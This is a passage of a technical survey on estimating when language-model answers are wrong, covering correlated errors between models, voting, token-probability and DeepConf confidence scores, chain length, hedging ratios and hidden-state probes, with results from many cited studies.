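A second model is less useful if it makes the same mistakes as the first. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, where random choice among the wrong options would give 33%. In a second comparison, of 349 models on mostly ten-option questions, they did so 42% of the time, against 13% for random choice. Models from the same developer matched more often, but so did pairs of more accurate models, even from different developers. Improving both models may therefore make their remaining errors more alike.

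More recent tests show the same pattern. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models which missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. In Ding's small check, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong on 14 of 46 questions and gave the same wrong answer on 10 of them. That overlap was larger than chance would produce, even allowing for each model's preference for certain answer letters.

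Tan and colleagues found much less overlap. When Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same one only 9.6% of the time. But Kim, Garg and colleagues considered only questions that both models got wrong, whereas Tan and colleagues also included those that Llama answered correctly. Tan and colleagues also required every Llama sample to repeat the error, and free-form wrong answers can differ in many more ways than multiple-choice ones.

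To judge a unanimous answer, we need to know how often the second model agrees when the answer is right and how often when it is wrong. Suppose a model's unanimous answers are right 80% of the time, and the second model agrees with 85% of the right ones. Suppose also that it makes its own error on half of the wrong ones, and that 60% of those errors match, so that it agrees with 30% of the wrong answers. The result depends on what the second model says:

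| Second model | Right answers per 100 | Wrong answers per 100 | Chance the answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees | 68 | 6 | 92% |
| Disagrees | 12 | 14 | 46% |

If the second model instead agreed with 60% of the wrong answers, an answer would have an 85% chance of being correct when the models agreed and a 60% chance when they disagreed. Disagreement would still be a warning, but agreement would raise the chance only slightly from the original 80%.

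Choosing a model from another developer doesn't guarantee a large improvement. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had 15 open-weight models judge whether fixed claims were true. If two models wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, then the rate at which both accept the same false claim is

p₁p₂ + ρ √[p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂)]

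If two models each have a 20% error rate and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both accept 9.8% of false claims. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%, while lowering both error rates to 15% and keeping the correlation at 0.36 reduces it to 6.8%. A more accurate second model can therefore help more than one whose errors are less correlated with the first model's.

Gorbett and colleagues used simple classifiers to read the judgments from the models' hidden states. Pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate of shared errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, the rate of shared errors rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. True-or-false claims are the hardest case for this kind of check because two wrong judgments always match, whereas two wrong numbers or names can differ.

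For the same reason, a limit on voting isn't always a limit on detecting errors. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) examines 67 models and points out that no method of choosing among their answers can be right on more than 1 − β of questions, where β is the share that every model gets wrong. But if the models give different wrong answers, their disagreement is still a sign not to trust the answer. Voting can also be less accurate than using the best model alone. On the Colombian law benchmark, a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Keeping the best model's answer and using the others only to check it avoids this loss.

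It also makes sense to measure agreement among one model's chains separately from agreement between models. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports that a panel of different models can be more accurate than repeated samples from one model, but that the panel's level of agreement is a less well calibrated guide to correctness. Pooling all the votes would hide the most informative pattern, in which one model always answers 15 and another always answers 12. A system that consults a second model only when the first model's chains disagree will miss this pattern. Hamidieh and colleagues found a second model most informative when the first model's chains agreed, so the system should check at least some unanimous answers.

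Gorbett and colleagues also propose a way to prove that two models share an error without having the right answer. They ask both models to judge a claim and its opposite separately, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that it is greater. If both models accept both claims, they must share an error, because one of the claims is false. After the researchers corrected for the models' tendency to say yes, the check exposed 30% to 78% of the shared errors in the models' text answers, depending on the dataset. In the remaining cases, at least one model accepted the false claim and rejected the true one, so its answers were consistent.

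## Reading token probabilities and length within a chain

Sampling ten chains takes about ten times as much compute as sampling one, so a warning sign within a single chain would be very useful. Token probabilities, which the model computes anyway, and chain length are two candidates that require almost no extra compute. When there are several chains, the same signals can also be used to weight or filter their votes.

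### Why the answer looks certain

The answer-token probability, the most obvious number to read, is usually close to 1 after a long chain. Once the model has written "so the total is 204", and perhaps checked the result, it does little more than copy 204 into the answer box.

Suppose each of the nine finished chains in the ten-chain example gives its own answer a probability of 0.99 and spreads the other 0.01 over numbers that no chain reached. Averaging over the nine chains gives:

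| Answer | Probability in a chain that reaches it | Average over nine chains | Vote share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 204 | 0.99 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| 212 | 0.99 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 198 | 0.99 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

The averages are almost the same as the vote shares, so the token probabilities have added nothing to the count.

Real models can be even more saturated than this. Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026), in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, tested Qwen3-8B in its reasoning mode on three sets of arithmetic word problems: GSM8K, SVAMP and GSMHard, a version of GSM8K with larger numbers. The model got 4.2%, 2.8% and 19.0% of the answers wrong, and the calibration error of the answer-token probability matched these error rates to three decimal places. This happens when the model gives every answer, right or wrong, a probability of almost 1.

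Althoubi cites Bahuguna's finding that chains that lost the vote had a median margin of 20.52 nats in favor of their own answers, a probability ratio of roughly 800 million to one. The margin for chains in the majority was about the same.

### Reading the probability before the chain ends

If the end of the chain is too late, one can try reading the probability earlier. *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models* read it 90% of the way through the chain. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) read it at 95% for Gemini 3 Flash and the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 on two multiple-choice benchmarks. After the model had finished, Kumaran cut its chain at that point, sent it back with a request for the current answer, and recorded the probability of each option. Kumaran then calibrated these probabilities with a scaling fitted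 on separate questions. The extra call did not change the answer that was scored.

The same cut did not work on harder questions. On SuperGPQA-hard, a set of expert-level questions with up to ten options, the models had often not chosen an answer by the 95% point. The probability at that point had an AUROC of about 0.52, close to guessing. Reading it after the full chain gave 0.58, which is still weak. Models that answered immediately, without a chain, had AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.80 on Kumaran's two easier benchmarks.

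The best point in a chain to take a reading therefore depends on when the model settles on an answer, which varies with the question. A fixed percentage of the chain's length will be too early for some chains and too late for others. Even a well-placed reading reflects only one chain, including any early misinterpretation of the question.

### When a higher probability goes with errors

Althoubi's finding that a higher answer probability can go with errors comes from a score that combined six signals, drawn from trained probes, token entropy, log-probability, length, agreement and hedging. For Qwen3-8B, the answer's log-probability had a weight of +0.129 with reasoning off and −0.176 with reasoning on, so a more probable answer lowered the score when reasoning was on.

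The weight was negative in both modes at 32 billion parameters (−0.080 with reasoning off and −0.379 with it on), so the reversal holds only for the smaller model. The weight was negative in all four reasoning models and positive in three of the other four. Althoubi's explanation is that the probability measures how firmly the chain has committed to an answer, and that firm commitment makes matters worse if the chain is wrong.

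A negative weight in a combined score is weaker evidence than an AUROC below 0.5. The negative weight means that, among answers with similar agreement, length and so on, the more probable ones were more often wrong. But the score also included token entropy, which measures nearly the same thing as log-probability. When two signals overlap this much, their separate weights can be unstable. The result is still a good reason to check the signal's direction on labelled questions before using it, and again if the reasoning mode changes.

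### Scores from the whole chain

A chain has thousands of other tokens, and most of them are less predictable than a repeated answer. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, introduced a widely studied set of scores based on them, called DeepConf. It starts with a confidence value for each position i:

Cᵢ = −(1/k) Σ log Pᵢ(j), summed over the k most likely tokens j

Confidence is high when one token takes nearly all the probability. That token contributes little to the score, but the other k − 1 have tiny probabilities, whose logarithms are large and negative, and the minus sign makes their contributions large and positive. With k = 2, probabilities of 0.98 and 0.01 give a confidence of 2.31, while 0.5 and 0.4 give 0.80.

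A trace confidence then summarizes these values over the chain. DeepConf averages them over a sliding window of, for example, 2,048 tokens, which it calls a group, and offers several summaries:

- Mean confidence is the average over every token in the chain.
- Lowest group confidence is the average in the least confident window.
- Bottom-10% confidence is the mean over the least confident tenth of the windows.
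- Tail confidence is the average over the last 2,048 tokens.

The windows help detect low confidence in one part of a chain. Suppose a chain of 20,000 tokens has a confidence of 12 everywhere except for one stretch of 2,048 tokens, where it drops to 8. The mean is 11.6, close to the 12 of a chain with no weak stretch, but the lowest group confidence is 8.

### Weighting votes and filtering chains

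DeepConf uses these scores to improve the vote. One option is to weight each chain's vote by its confidence. Another is to discard the less confident chains first and hold a weighted vote among the rest. Fu and colleagues generated 4,096 chains per problem, repeatedly drew 512 of them, and averaged the accuracy over 64 draws. The table gives results on AIME and two other mathematics competitions, HMMT and BRUMO:

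| Model and benchmark | One chain | Plain vote | Weighted by mean confidence | Top 10% by tail confidence | Top 10% by bottom-10% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B, HMMT 2025 | 58.1 | 69.6 | 69.9 | 83.9 | 79.5 |
| DeepSeek-8B, AIME 2025 | 76.9 | 82.3 | 82.3 | 87.4 | 87.5 |
| Qwen3-32B, AIME 2024 | 80.6 | 85.3 | 85.7 | 89.4 | 90.8 |
| Qwen3-32B, BRUMO 2025 | 78.0 | 93.3 | 93.3 | 91.2 | 93.3 |
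| gpt-oss-120b, AIME 2025 | 91.8 | 97.0 | 97.1 | 99.9 | 98.1 |
| gpt-oss-120b, HMMT 2025 | 78.9 | 92.9 | 92.9 | 88.9 | 90.5 |

Weighting by mean confidence changed accuracy by only −0.1 to +0.4 points across the 14 combinations of model and benchmark. Keeping the top 10% of chains by tail confidence raised accuracy in 11 combinations and lowered it in three. The average gain was 2.3 points, mostly because DeepSeek-8B gained 5.5 points on average, while the other two models gained about half a point each. With bottom-10% confidence, accuracy rose in seven combinations, fell in five and stayed the same in two.

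These benchmarks are also small. HMMT 2025 has 30 problems, so DeepSeek-8B's gain of 14.3 points is about four problems. Drawing many sets of chains reduces the noise from sampling, but not the uncertainty from having so few problems. Fu and colleagues attribute the losses to models being overconfident on problems they get wrong, and suggest keeping 90% of the chains as a safer choice. That setting usually gave about the same accuracy as the plain vote.

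Weighting has little effect because chains for the same problem rarely differ enough in confidence to change the result. To overturn a 6–4 vote, for example, the four minority chains would need to be at least 1.5 times as confident on average as the other six. Filtering can easily change the winner because it in effect gives most chains a weight of zero.

Althoubi compared weighted with plain voting 280 times, across seven methods, eight models and five benchmarks, with eight chains per problem, and found no significant benefit from weighting. Before correction for the number of tests, only five comparisons were significant at the 5% level, when about 14 would be expected by chance. The weighted and plain votes chose the same answer 98.5% of the time. When they differed, the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time.

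This agrees with what Fu and colleagues found for mean confidence, but Althoubi did not test filtering. The two studies also differ greatly in scale. The top 10% of 512 chains is about 51, whereas the top 10% of eight is less than one. DeepConf's best results come from a setting that takes too much compute for most people to use on everyday questions.

Filtering also changes the meaning of the vote share. If the three most confident chains in the ten-chain example all end in 204, keeping only those raises the vote share from 0.67 to 1. The new figure describes only the most confident chains, so the increase doesn't mean the model is more certain. A system that filters chains to choose an answer should keep the unfiltered counts for estimating uncertainty, or calibrate the filtered share separately on labelled questions.

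### Stopping weak chains early

Lowest group confidence can be computed while a chain is still running, so DeepConf can also stop a chain before it finishes:

1. Run 16 chains to the end and compute the lowest group confidence of each.
2. Set a threshold that would keep the top 10% of them (a setting called DeepConf-low) or the top 90% (DeepConf-high).
3. Start new chains, and stop any chain as soon as the confidence of its current window falls below the threshold.
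4. Hold a weighted vote among the chains that pass. Finish when one answer has at least 95% of the weight, or after 512 chains.

DeepConf-low generated 44% to 85% fewer tokens than a full run of 512 chains across 12 combinations of model and benchmark. Accuracy rose in eight of them, by up to 7.8 points, and fell by less than a point in three. For gpt-oss-120b on AIME 2025, the total dropped from 323 million tokens to 49 million, while accuracy rose from 97.1% to 97.9%. DeepConf-high generated 19% to 59% fewer tokens, and accuracy never fell by more than 0.9 points.

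Some of these savings come from the 95% rule, which would save tokens on easy questions without any confidence score. The fairer comparison is with running fewer chains. Mallappa (2026) made that comparison in *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, sampling 16 chains per problem from a 1.5-billion-parameter distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 on 200 MATH-500 problems and 300 GSM8K problems. With half the full compute on MATH-500, sampling fewer chains gave 90.0% accuracy, compared with 88.4% for the best of several early-stopping rules. On GSM8K, the methods were within 0.6 points of each other.

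Mallappa simulated early stopping on finished chains from one small model and did not include the 95% rule, so the test doesn't refute DeepConf's results on larger models and harder problems. But anyone considering early stopping should first check how much compute a smaller K would save.

### Treating average token probability as confidence

DeepConf's confidence scores can't be read as probabilities, since they can take values such as 12. Ma and colleagues tested a simpler score that lies between 0 and 1, the average probability of the tokens the model wrote. They compared averages over the whole output with averages over the answer tokens alone, for five models and three datasets. They report that the whole-output average had the lower calibration error for every combination of model and dataset.

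For Qwen3-8B in reasoning mode, the error fell from 0.042 to 0.006 on GSM8K and from 0.028 to 0.017 on SVAMP, but only from 0.190 to 0.144 on GSMHard. With a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model, the same average had an error of 0.588 on GSMHard, so the method is far from reliable on harder problems.

Even the low calibration errors on the two easier datasets may be partly luck. Assigning Qwen3-8B a confidence of 0.955 on every question would have given errors of 0.003, 0.017 and 0.145, almost the same as the reported ones. The average token probability seems to stay in a narrow range whatever the dataset, and the model's accuracy on the two easier datasets happens to be close to that range. Low calibration error alone therefore doesn't show that the average is useful for finding mistakes.

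However, the average token probability can still help somewhat to rank answers. Ma and colleagues plotted its running value for a Llama model on GSM8K and found that it started out similar for correct and incorrect outputs, then tended to rise in correct ones and fall in incorrect ones. The geometric mean, which a few improbable tokens can lower sharply, often had a lower calibration error than the ordinary mean, particularly on GSMHard. Ma and colleagues suggest that an occasional improbable step is evidence of a mistake.

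They also tried correcting the scores with labelled examples. One method, isotonic regression, fits a curve that never falls. For Qwen3-8B on GSMHard, it cut the calibration error of the answer-token probability from 0.190 to 0.034. Most of this improvement must come from lowering the scores overall, because the curve can do little to separate scores that are nearly all 1.

The corrections did not always work on other datasets or models. For a Llama model, a curve fitted on GSM8K lowered the error on GSMHard by 0.209, but one fitted on GSMHard raised the error on GSM8K by 0.189. Applying another model's GSM8K curve to Llama raised its error by 0.458. The labelled examples should therefore come from the same model and from questions of similar difficulty.

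### Length as the baseline to beat

Longer chains are more often wrong, probably because a long chain is partly a sign of a hard question. Measuring length requires only a token count, not token probabilities or hidden states, and many providers report that count even when they hide the chain.

Chain length is a strong signal in mathematics. In Althoubi's data, its AUROC was between 0.838 and 0.929 on MATH-500, depending on the model, and reached 0.965 on AMC problems. It was much lower on multiple-choice questions, between 0.521 and 0.798.

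Devic, Peale and colleagues had already proposed length as a confidence signal in *Trace Length Is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models* (2026). By Althoubi's account, they found AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.79 for reasoning models and 0.56 to 0.60 for base models, and concluded that training a model to reason is what makes length informative. Althoubi disagrees. On MATH-500, length averaged an AUROC of 0.872 for reasoning models and 0.878 for non-reasoning models, and the best single result came from Gemma-3-27B, which has no reasoning training.

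Althoubi attributes the difference to the kind of question. Devic and colleagues used knowledge and multiple-choice benchmarks, where responses tend to be similar in length, while solutions to open-ended mathematics problems vary widely in length. This explanation fits the data from both studies, although neither varied the answer format while keeping the questions the same.

Length transfers poorly between kinds of question. For all eight models, its AUROC was lower on Althoubi's other four benchmarks than on MATH-500, by 0.079 to 0.220, and for six of the models it fell more than any other signal's. A fixed length cutoff would transfer even worse, because a chain of 8,000 tokens may be unusually long for a school problem but unusually short for an olympiad problem.

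Token limits and grading can also make length look like a better predictor of errors than it is. If an evaluator counts unfinished chains as wrong, the longest chains are automatically marked wrong. Mallappa leaves these chains out when measuring how well a score ranks the others. Althoubi counted unmatched multiple-choice responses as wrong. These tended to be long, which made length look somewhat better on those questions, especially for the Gemma models.

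### Whether trace confidence adds anything to length

Measuring length takes almost no computation, so a more elaborate score should have to outperform length alone. Mallappa's main finding is that lowest group confidence did not outperform it. The test used problems with both right and wrong chains and measured how often the score ranked a right chain above a wrong one (AUROC). On MATH-500, lowest group confidence had an AUROC of 0.585, while ranking the chains from shortest to longest gave 0.715. On GSM8K the figures were 0.625 and 0.636. After Mallappa removed the part of the score that length could predict, the AUROC was 0.486 on MATH-500 and 0.520 on GSM8K, both close to guessing.

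Part of the reason is that a minimum over more windows tends to be lower, just as the coldest day in a year tends to be colder than the coldest day in a month. Token confidence drifts slowly along a chain, and averaging over 2,048 tokens does not remove the drift. If confidence varied independently from one position to the next, the averaging would smooth out nearly all the variation and the effect would be small.

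Mallappa confirmed this within single MATH-500 chains. As the examined part of a chain grew from 2,048 to 6,144 tokens, its lowest group confidence fell by 0.74. Shuffling the tokens, which removes the drift but keeps the same values, reduced that drop to 0.15.

Larger models give a more favorable picture. Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *U-Space*, tested Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.5 27B and Magistral Small on four benchmarks. To control for length, they sorted the outputs into ten groups by token count and measured AUROC within each group:

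| Score | AUROC | AUROC among outputs of similar length |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.686 | 0.524 |
| DeepConf | 0.678 | 0.660 |
| Average token entropy | 0.673 | 0.658 |
| Semantic entropy, ten samples | 0.678 | 0.660 |

DeepConf lost very little, so in these models it measured something besides length. It also ranked answers as well from a single chain as semantic entropy did from ten samples. The best score in the study, 0.711, came from combining average token entropy with a reading of the model's hidden states.

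Model size may explain the disagreement, but the two studies also made different comparisons. Mallappa compared chains for the same problem, which matters for choosing among them, while Braun and colleagues compared answers to different questions, which is what estimating an answer's uncertainty requires. A score may help identify hard questions without showing which of two chains for one question is right. Mallappa's result is therefore stronger evidence against using lowest group confidence to filter chains than against using it to flag doubtful answers.

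Another approach looks at how uncertainty changes over a chain. In *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026) summarized each chain's uncertainty with features such as its average in the early, middle and late parts and its overall slope, then trained a classifier on chains labelled correct or incorrect. On GSM8K, the classifier's AUROC reached 0.807 for one model, and 0.801 from the first 300 tokens alone, which suggests that some errors can be detected early. Uncertainty fell more steeply in correct chains than in incorrect ones.

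Most of the advantage over mean confidence came from models without reasoning training. On GSM8K, the classifier had an AUROC of 0.783 for Llama 3.1, compared with 0.491 for mean confidence. For a small distilled DeepSeek-R1 model the figures were 0.786 and 0.703, and for Qwen3 with 0.6 billion parameters, 0.727 and 0.728. Some of the features require computing gradients through the model, which is impractical through an API.

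Zhao (2026), in *Entropy Trajectory Shape Predicts LLM Reasoning Reliability*, used sampled answers instead of token probabilities to measure uncertainty. After each step of a chain, Zhao sampled five quick answers from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model without reasoning training and computed their entropy. On the full GSM8K test set, the final answer was right 93.2% of the time when the entropy never rose from one step to the next, and 81.7% otherwise. The total drop in entropy did not predict correctness.

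In a smaller run of 300 problems, Zhao compared this signal with length using the area under the risk–coverage curve, an average error rate over all levels of coverage. The entropy signal scored 0.311 and length scored 0.310, where lower is better. But the entropy signal did better at 74% coverage, with 68.8% accuracy on the problems it ranked highest, compared with 65.6% on those with the shortest chains.

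### Hedging and checking

A model that writes "maybe", "wait" or "perhaps" often seems less sure of its answer. But in Althoubi's test of Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, a count of such words was informative only because longer chains contain more of almost every word. The count had an AUROC of 0.807, which fell to 0.474, slightly worse than guessing, after Althoubi removed the effect of length.

The rate of hedging may still carry a little information. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) controlled for length and compared the number of hedging words per thousand characters in right and wrong attempts. The rate was clearly higher in wrong attempts on the abstract grid puzzles in H-ARC. On a second task, the difference was in the same direction but too uncertain to count as evidence.

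Pandey, Raghu and Pandey (2026), in *SELFDOUBT*, propose that hedging matters less if the model goes on to check its work. Their main signal is the hedge-to-verify ratio:

HVR = number of hedging expressions / (number of checking expressions + 1)

Checking expressions include "let me check" and "substitute back". A chain with six hedges has a ratio of 2 if it contains two checks and a ratio of 1 if it contains five. Because models word hedges and checks differently, the method builds a separate word list for each model. It takes phrases that appear in at least nine of 90 unlabelled chains and uses text embeddings to decide whether each is closer in meaning to hedging or to checking.

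Pandey and colleagues tested seven reasoning models on three multiple-choice benchmarks. Chains without hedging made up 25.4% of the total, and 96.1% of them reached the right answer, compared with about 80% of all chains. The researchers read the 54 wrong answers in this group and attributed 46 to grading errors or ambiguous questions, which would raise the accuracy to 99.4%. That figure is probably too high, because they rechecked only the answers marked wrong, and some of those marked right may also have been graded incorrectly.

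The full SELFDOUBT score adds the ratio to the model's stated confidence after putting both on a common scale. Its mean AUROC was 0.790, compared with 0.741 for semantic entropy from ten samples. Length combined with stated confidence did nearly as well, at 0.775. The difference was statistically significant for the four models that show their full chains, but not over all 21 combinations of model and benchmark. The ratio alone had an AUROC of 0.751 and length alone 0.696, but all the questions were multiple-choice, where length works least well. SELFDOUBT has not yet been shown to beat length on open-ended mathematics.

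The rule of trusting chains without hedges may also work partly because those chains tend to be shorter. Suppose a model hedges at random about once every 500 tokens, whether or not it is right. A 500-token chain would then contain no hedges 37% of the time, and a 2,000-token chain only 2% of the time. Chains without hedges would be mostly short, and so more often right. Comparing chains of similar length would show how much of the 96.1% is due to length.

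The share of chains that pass the rule also varies widely between models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had no hedges in 53.3% of its chains, Qwen3 4B in 4.3% and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 0.9%. Gemini's share was only seven chains, and three of them were wrong. For Claude and Gemini, the method reads the provider's summary of the chain instead of the original text, so a provider could make more answers pass by writing its summaries in a more confident style, without making the answers more reliable.

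## Training a probe on the model's hidden states

Before a language model gives each possible next token a probability, it computes hidden states, which are long lists of numbers that hold its intermediate results. For every token, each layer in the model takes the list from the layer below and changes it using information from earlier tokens. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, has 28 layers and lists of 3,584 numbers. The model computes token probabilities only from the top layer's list, so the hidden states may contain information about the answer that the probabilities don't show.

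A probe is a small classifier that learns from labelled examples which patterns in the model's hidden states tend to go with right answers, so nobody needs to know what any single number in those states means.

### The training procedure

1. Run the model on questions with known answers, drawing one or more chains for each.
2. Label each chain 1 if its final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. Choose a layer and a token position, and save the hidden state there for every chain. At the last token of the question, the model has read the problem but written nothing. At the last token of the chain, the hidden state can reflect everything the model wrote. Middle and late layers usually work best, and a validation set can settle the choice.
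4. Fit a logistic regression to the saved states.
5. Test it on new questions, and then on a kind of question that was missing from the training data.

For a hidden state h, the logistic regression gives the probability that the answer is right as

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

where w holds one weight for each number in h, and b is a constant. If w·h + b is 0, then p is 0.5, and if it is 2, p is 0.88. Training looks for the w and b that minimize

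L = −(1/N) Σ [yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)] + c‖w‖²

where yᵢ is the label of chain i. The sum penalizes confident mistakes most heavily. The last term keeps the weights small, which matters because 3,584 weights can fit a few hundred chains perfectly by coincidence.

All the chains for one question have to go in the same set, either training or test. Otherwise the probe can learn to identify the question and predict the outcomes of its test chains from those of its training chains. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, reports that a random split without this grouping had inflated the results of earlier work on the same model.

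### Choosing what to predict

The label doesn't have to be the correctness of one chain's answer:

| Training target | What the labels require | What the score estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness of this answer | One chain per question and a reference answer | Whether this chain's answer is right |
| Success rate | Several chains per question and a reference answer | How often the model gets the question right |
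| Semantic entropy | Several chains per question, no reference answer | How much the model's answers would vary |

A success rate gives a probe more information than a single outcome. If the model gets a question right in seven runs out of ten, the label is 0.7, while a single run would give 1 or 0 depending on luck. But every chain for that question has the same label, so a probe trained on these labels can't learn to tell the question's good chains from its bad ones.

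Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, trained probes to predict success from the hidden state before the model wrote anything. For gpt-oss-20b on mathematics, a linear probe predicted whether a vote over five chains would be right with an AUROC of 0.78 at the model's low reasoning setting, 0.70 at medium and 0.64 at high. The model's accuracy rose from 86.6% at low to 92.0% at high. One likely reason the probe did worse at higher settings is that longer chains leave more of the outcome undecided when the model has only read the question. A larger, nonlinear probe scored 0.79, 0.67 and 0.76, which might mean that the hidden state still contains the information in a form that is harder for a linear probe to use. This explanation is doubtful, because the nonlinear probe did much worse than the linear one at the high setting when predicting the success rate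 on another set of problems.

The success rate can also be measured from partway through a chain. Luo, Dahan and Zhu (2026), in *What Am I Missing?*, paused Qwen3 models during a solution, had them write a question about their own reasoning, and trained a probe on the hidden states before and after that question. The probe predicted what fraction of continuations would be right, with Brier scores from 0.157 for the 1.7-billion-parameter model to 0.121 for the 14-billion one. These scores are hard to judge without knowing how often the models were right, because always guessing 90% for a model that is right 90% of the time would score 0.09.

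### Semantic entropy probes

Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, proposed predicting semantic entropy from a hidden state. For each training question, they saved a hidden state from one response, sampled ten more responses at temperature 1, and computed the semantic entropy of those ten. They then split the questions into high and low entropy and fitted a logistic regression to tell the groups apart.

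Training needs no correctness labels, so any collection of questions will do. Once trained, the probe needs a single response, or only the question if it reads the hidden state at the question's last token. In that case, one forward pass is enough, with no text generation. The probes recognized high-entropy questions with an AUROC of roughly 0.7 to 0.95, depending on the model and dataset, and did only slightly worse when they read hidden states from before generation rather than after it.

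Kossen and colleagues also used the semantic entropy probes to detect wrong answers. On the kinds of questions used in training, these probes did about as well as probes trained on correctness, with average differences between −2.0 and +2.8 points of AUROC across six settings. On datasets left out of training, the semantic entropy probes were better by 2.2 to 10.5 points. The researchers' explanation is that the spread of a model's answers is a property of the model itself, while a correctness probe may learn which topics are hard in its training set. The semantic entropy probes still did not match semantic entropy computed from ten samples.

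In one check, the researchers gave Llama-2-7B a passage containing the answer to each trivia question. Its accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, and its semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's estimate fell too, although its training data included no questions with passages. On a biomedical dataset, however, some of the very high AUROCs probably came from the probe recognizing yes-or-no questions, which allow few different answers.

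A semantic entropy probe also shares the main weakness of semantic entropy. If every sampled answer is wrong in the same way, the training label is "low entropy", so the probe learns to predict low uncertainty for that question. The experiments tested no reasoning models, and the longer answers averaged only about 100 characters.

### Intermediate answers in a reasoning model

Reasoning models often reach an answer, question it, and try again. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, used these repeated attempts to get many labelled examples from each chain. They split chains at phrases such as "wait" and "double-check", merged the pieces so that each contained one intermediate answer, and had Gemini 2.0 Flash judge whether that answer was right. The probe's input was the last layer's hidden state at the last token of each piece. The probe could have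 one hidden layer, but in many cases logistic regression worked best.

They tested six reasoning models, five of them distilled from DeepSeek-R1, on three mathematics datasets and a set of logic puzzles called KnowLogic. On new questions from the same dataset the probe was trained on, AUROC was mostly above 0.7, and the calibration error was 0.10 or lower in 21 of 24 combinations of model and dataset. The highest AUROC, above 0.9 on AIME, is based on only 104 intermediate answers from 25 problems.

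Performance on other datasets was less even. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, each cell gives the AUROC followed by the calibration error:

| Trained on | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | KnowLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.82, 0.05 | 0.80, 0.08 | 0.69, 0.25 | 0.56, 0.10 |
| MATH | 0.83, 0.04 | 0.84, 0.03 | 0.76, 0.28 | 0.63, 0.08 |
| KnowLogic | 0.77, 0.17 | 0.74, 0.19 | 0.81, 0.31 | 0.67, 0.07 |

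Probes often ranked answers well on a new dataset even when they were poorly calibrated on it. The logic probe ranked AIME answers about as well as a probe trained on AIME, which had an AUROC of 0.80, but its calibration error was three times as large. For the probes trained on easier mathematics, part of the error probably comes from the difference in difficulty. This model's intermediate answers were right 71% of the time on GSM8K and 77% on MATH, but only 35% on AIME, so a probe trained on the easier sets will overestimate how often AIME answers are right.

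The hidden states also contained some information about whether an answer would be right before the model wrote it. On MATH, a probe's accuracy was about 65% a tenth of the way to the next intermediate answer, 69% halfway, 74% at the 95% point, and 79% at its peak. Accuracy is a poor measure here, because always predicting "right" would score about 77%. The shape of the rise is more informative. Accuracy rose steeply over the first and last tenths and little in between, which suggests that some of the signal is present early and more appears as the model settles on its answer.

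Zhang, Chen and colleagues also used the probe to stop chains early. When they ended each chain at the first intermediate answer that scored above 0.9, accuracy on MATH stayed at 88.6% and the number of tokens fell by 19%.

A probe trained on a version of Llama without reasoning training did much worse. Zhang, Chen and colleagues suggest that training on long chains strengthens the model's internal representation of correctness. But a long chain also contains more written clues about whether the answer is correct, such as a successful check or a contradiction the model identifies, and a probe may be detecting the effects of that text.

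### Comparing a probe with cheaper signals

A high AUROC doesn't show that the hidden states were necessary to predict errors. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) gives the example of questions about events before and after a model's training cutoff. If the earlier questions are all easy, a probe can predict errors by detecting that a question mentions 2025. The remedy is to train a second classifier on features of the question, such as its year, subject, length and keywords, and count only the probe's improvement over that classifier.

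Question difficulty accounts for much of what a probe detects. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) gave three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters the same questions and tried to predict whether each model would answer correctly, using either its own hidden states or another model's. The other model's hidden states generally worked about as well. This was possible because two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics problems. When only one of the two was right, a model's own hidden states predicted its correctness about 5% better on factual questions and no better in mathematics. So in mathematics, a probe that reads only the question seems to measure mostly how hard the question is for any model.

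Kirin instead looked for a signal early in the chain. It used Ouro-RLTT, a small reasoning model that passes each token through its 48 layers four times. The task was to label a statement in a logic puzzle as true, false or unknown. Kirin read the hidden states over the first 48 tokens of each chain and kept only chains that had not yet stated an answer. The probe had an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for token probabilities.

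Most of that lead disappeared on a second set of 1,164 harder questions, where Kirin added facts about each question to the baseline, such as the number of rules and the length of the proof. The baseline scored 0.681, the hidden states 0.683, and the two together 0.734. Combining them improved on the baseline by 0.053 (95% interval −0.006 to 0.109). The baseline had an unfair advantage because it was given the correct option.

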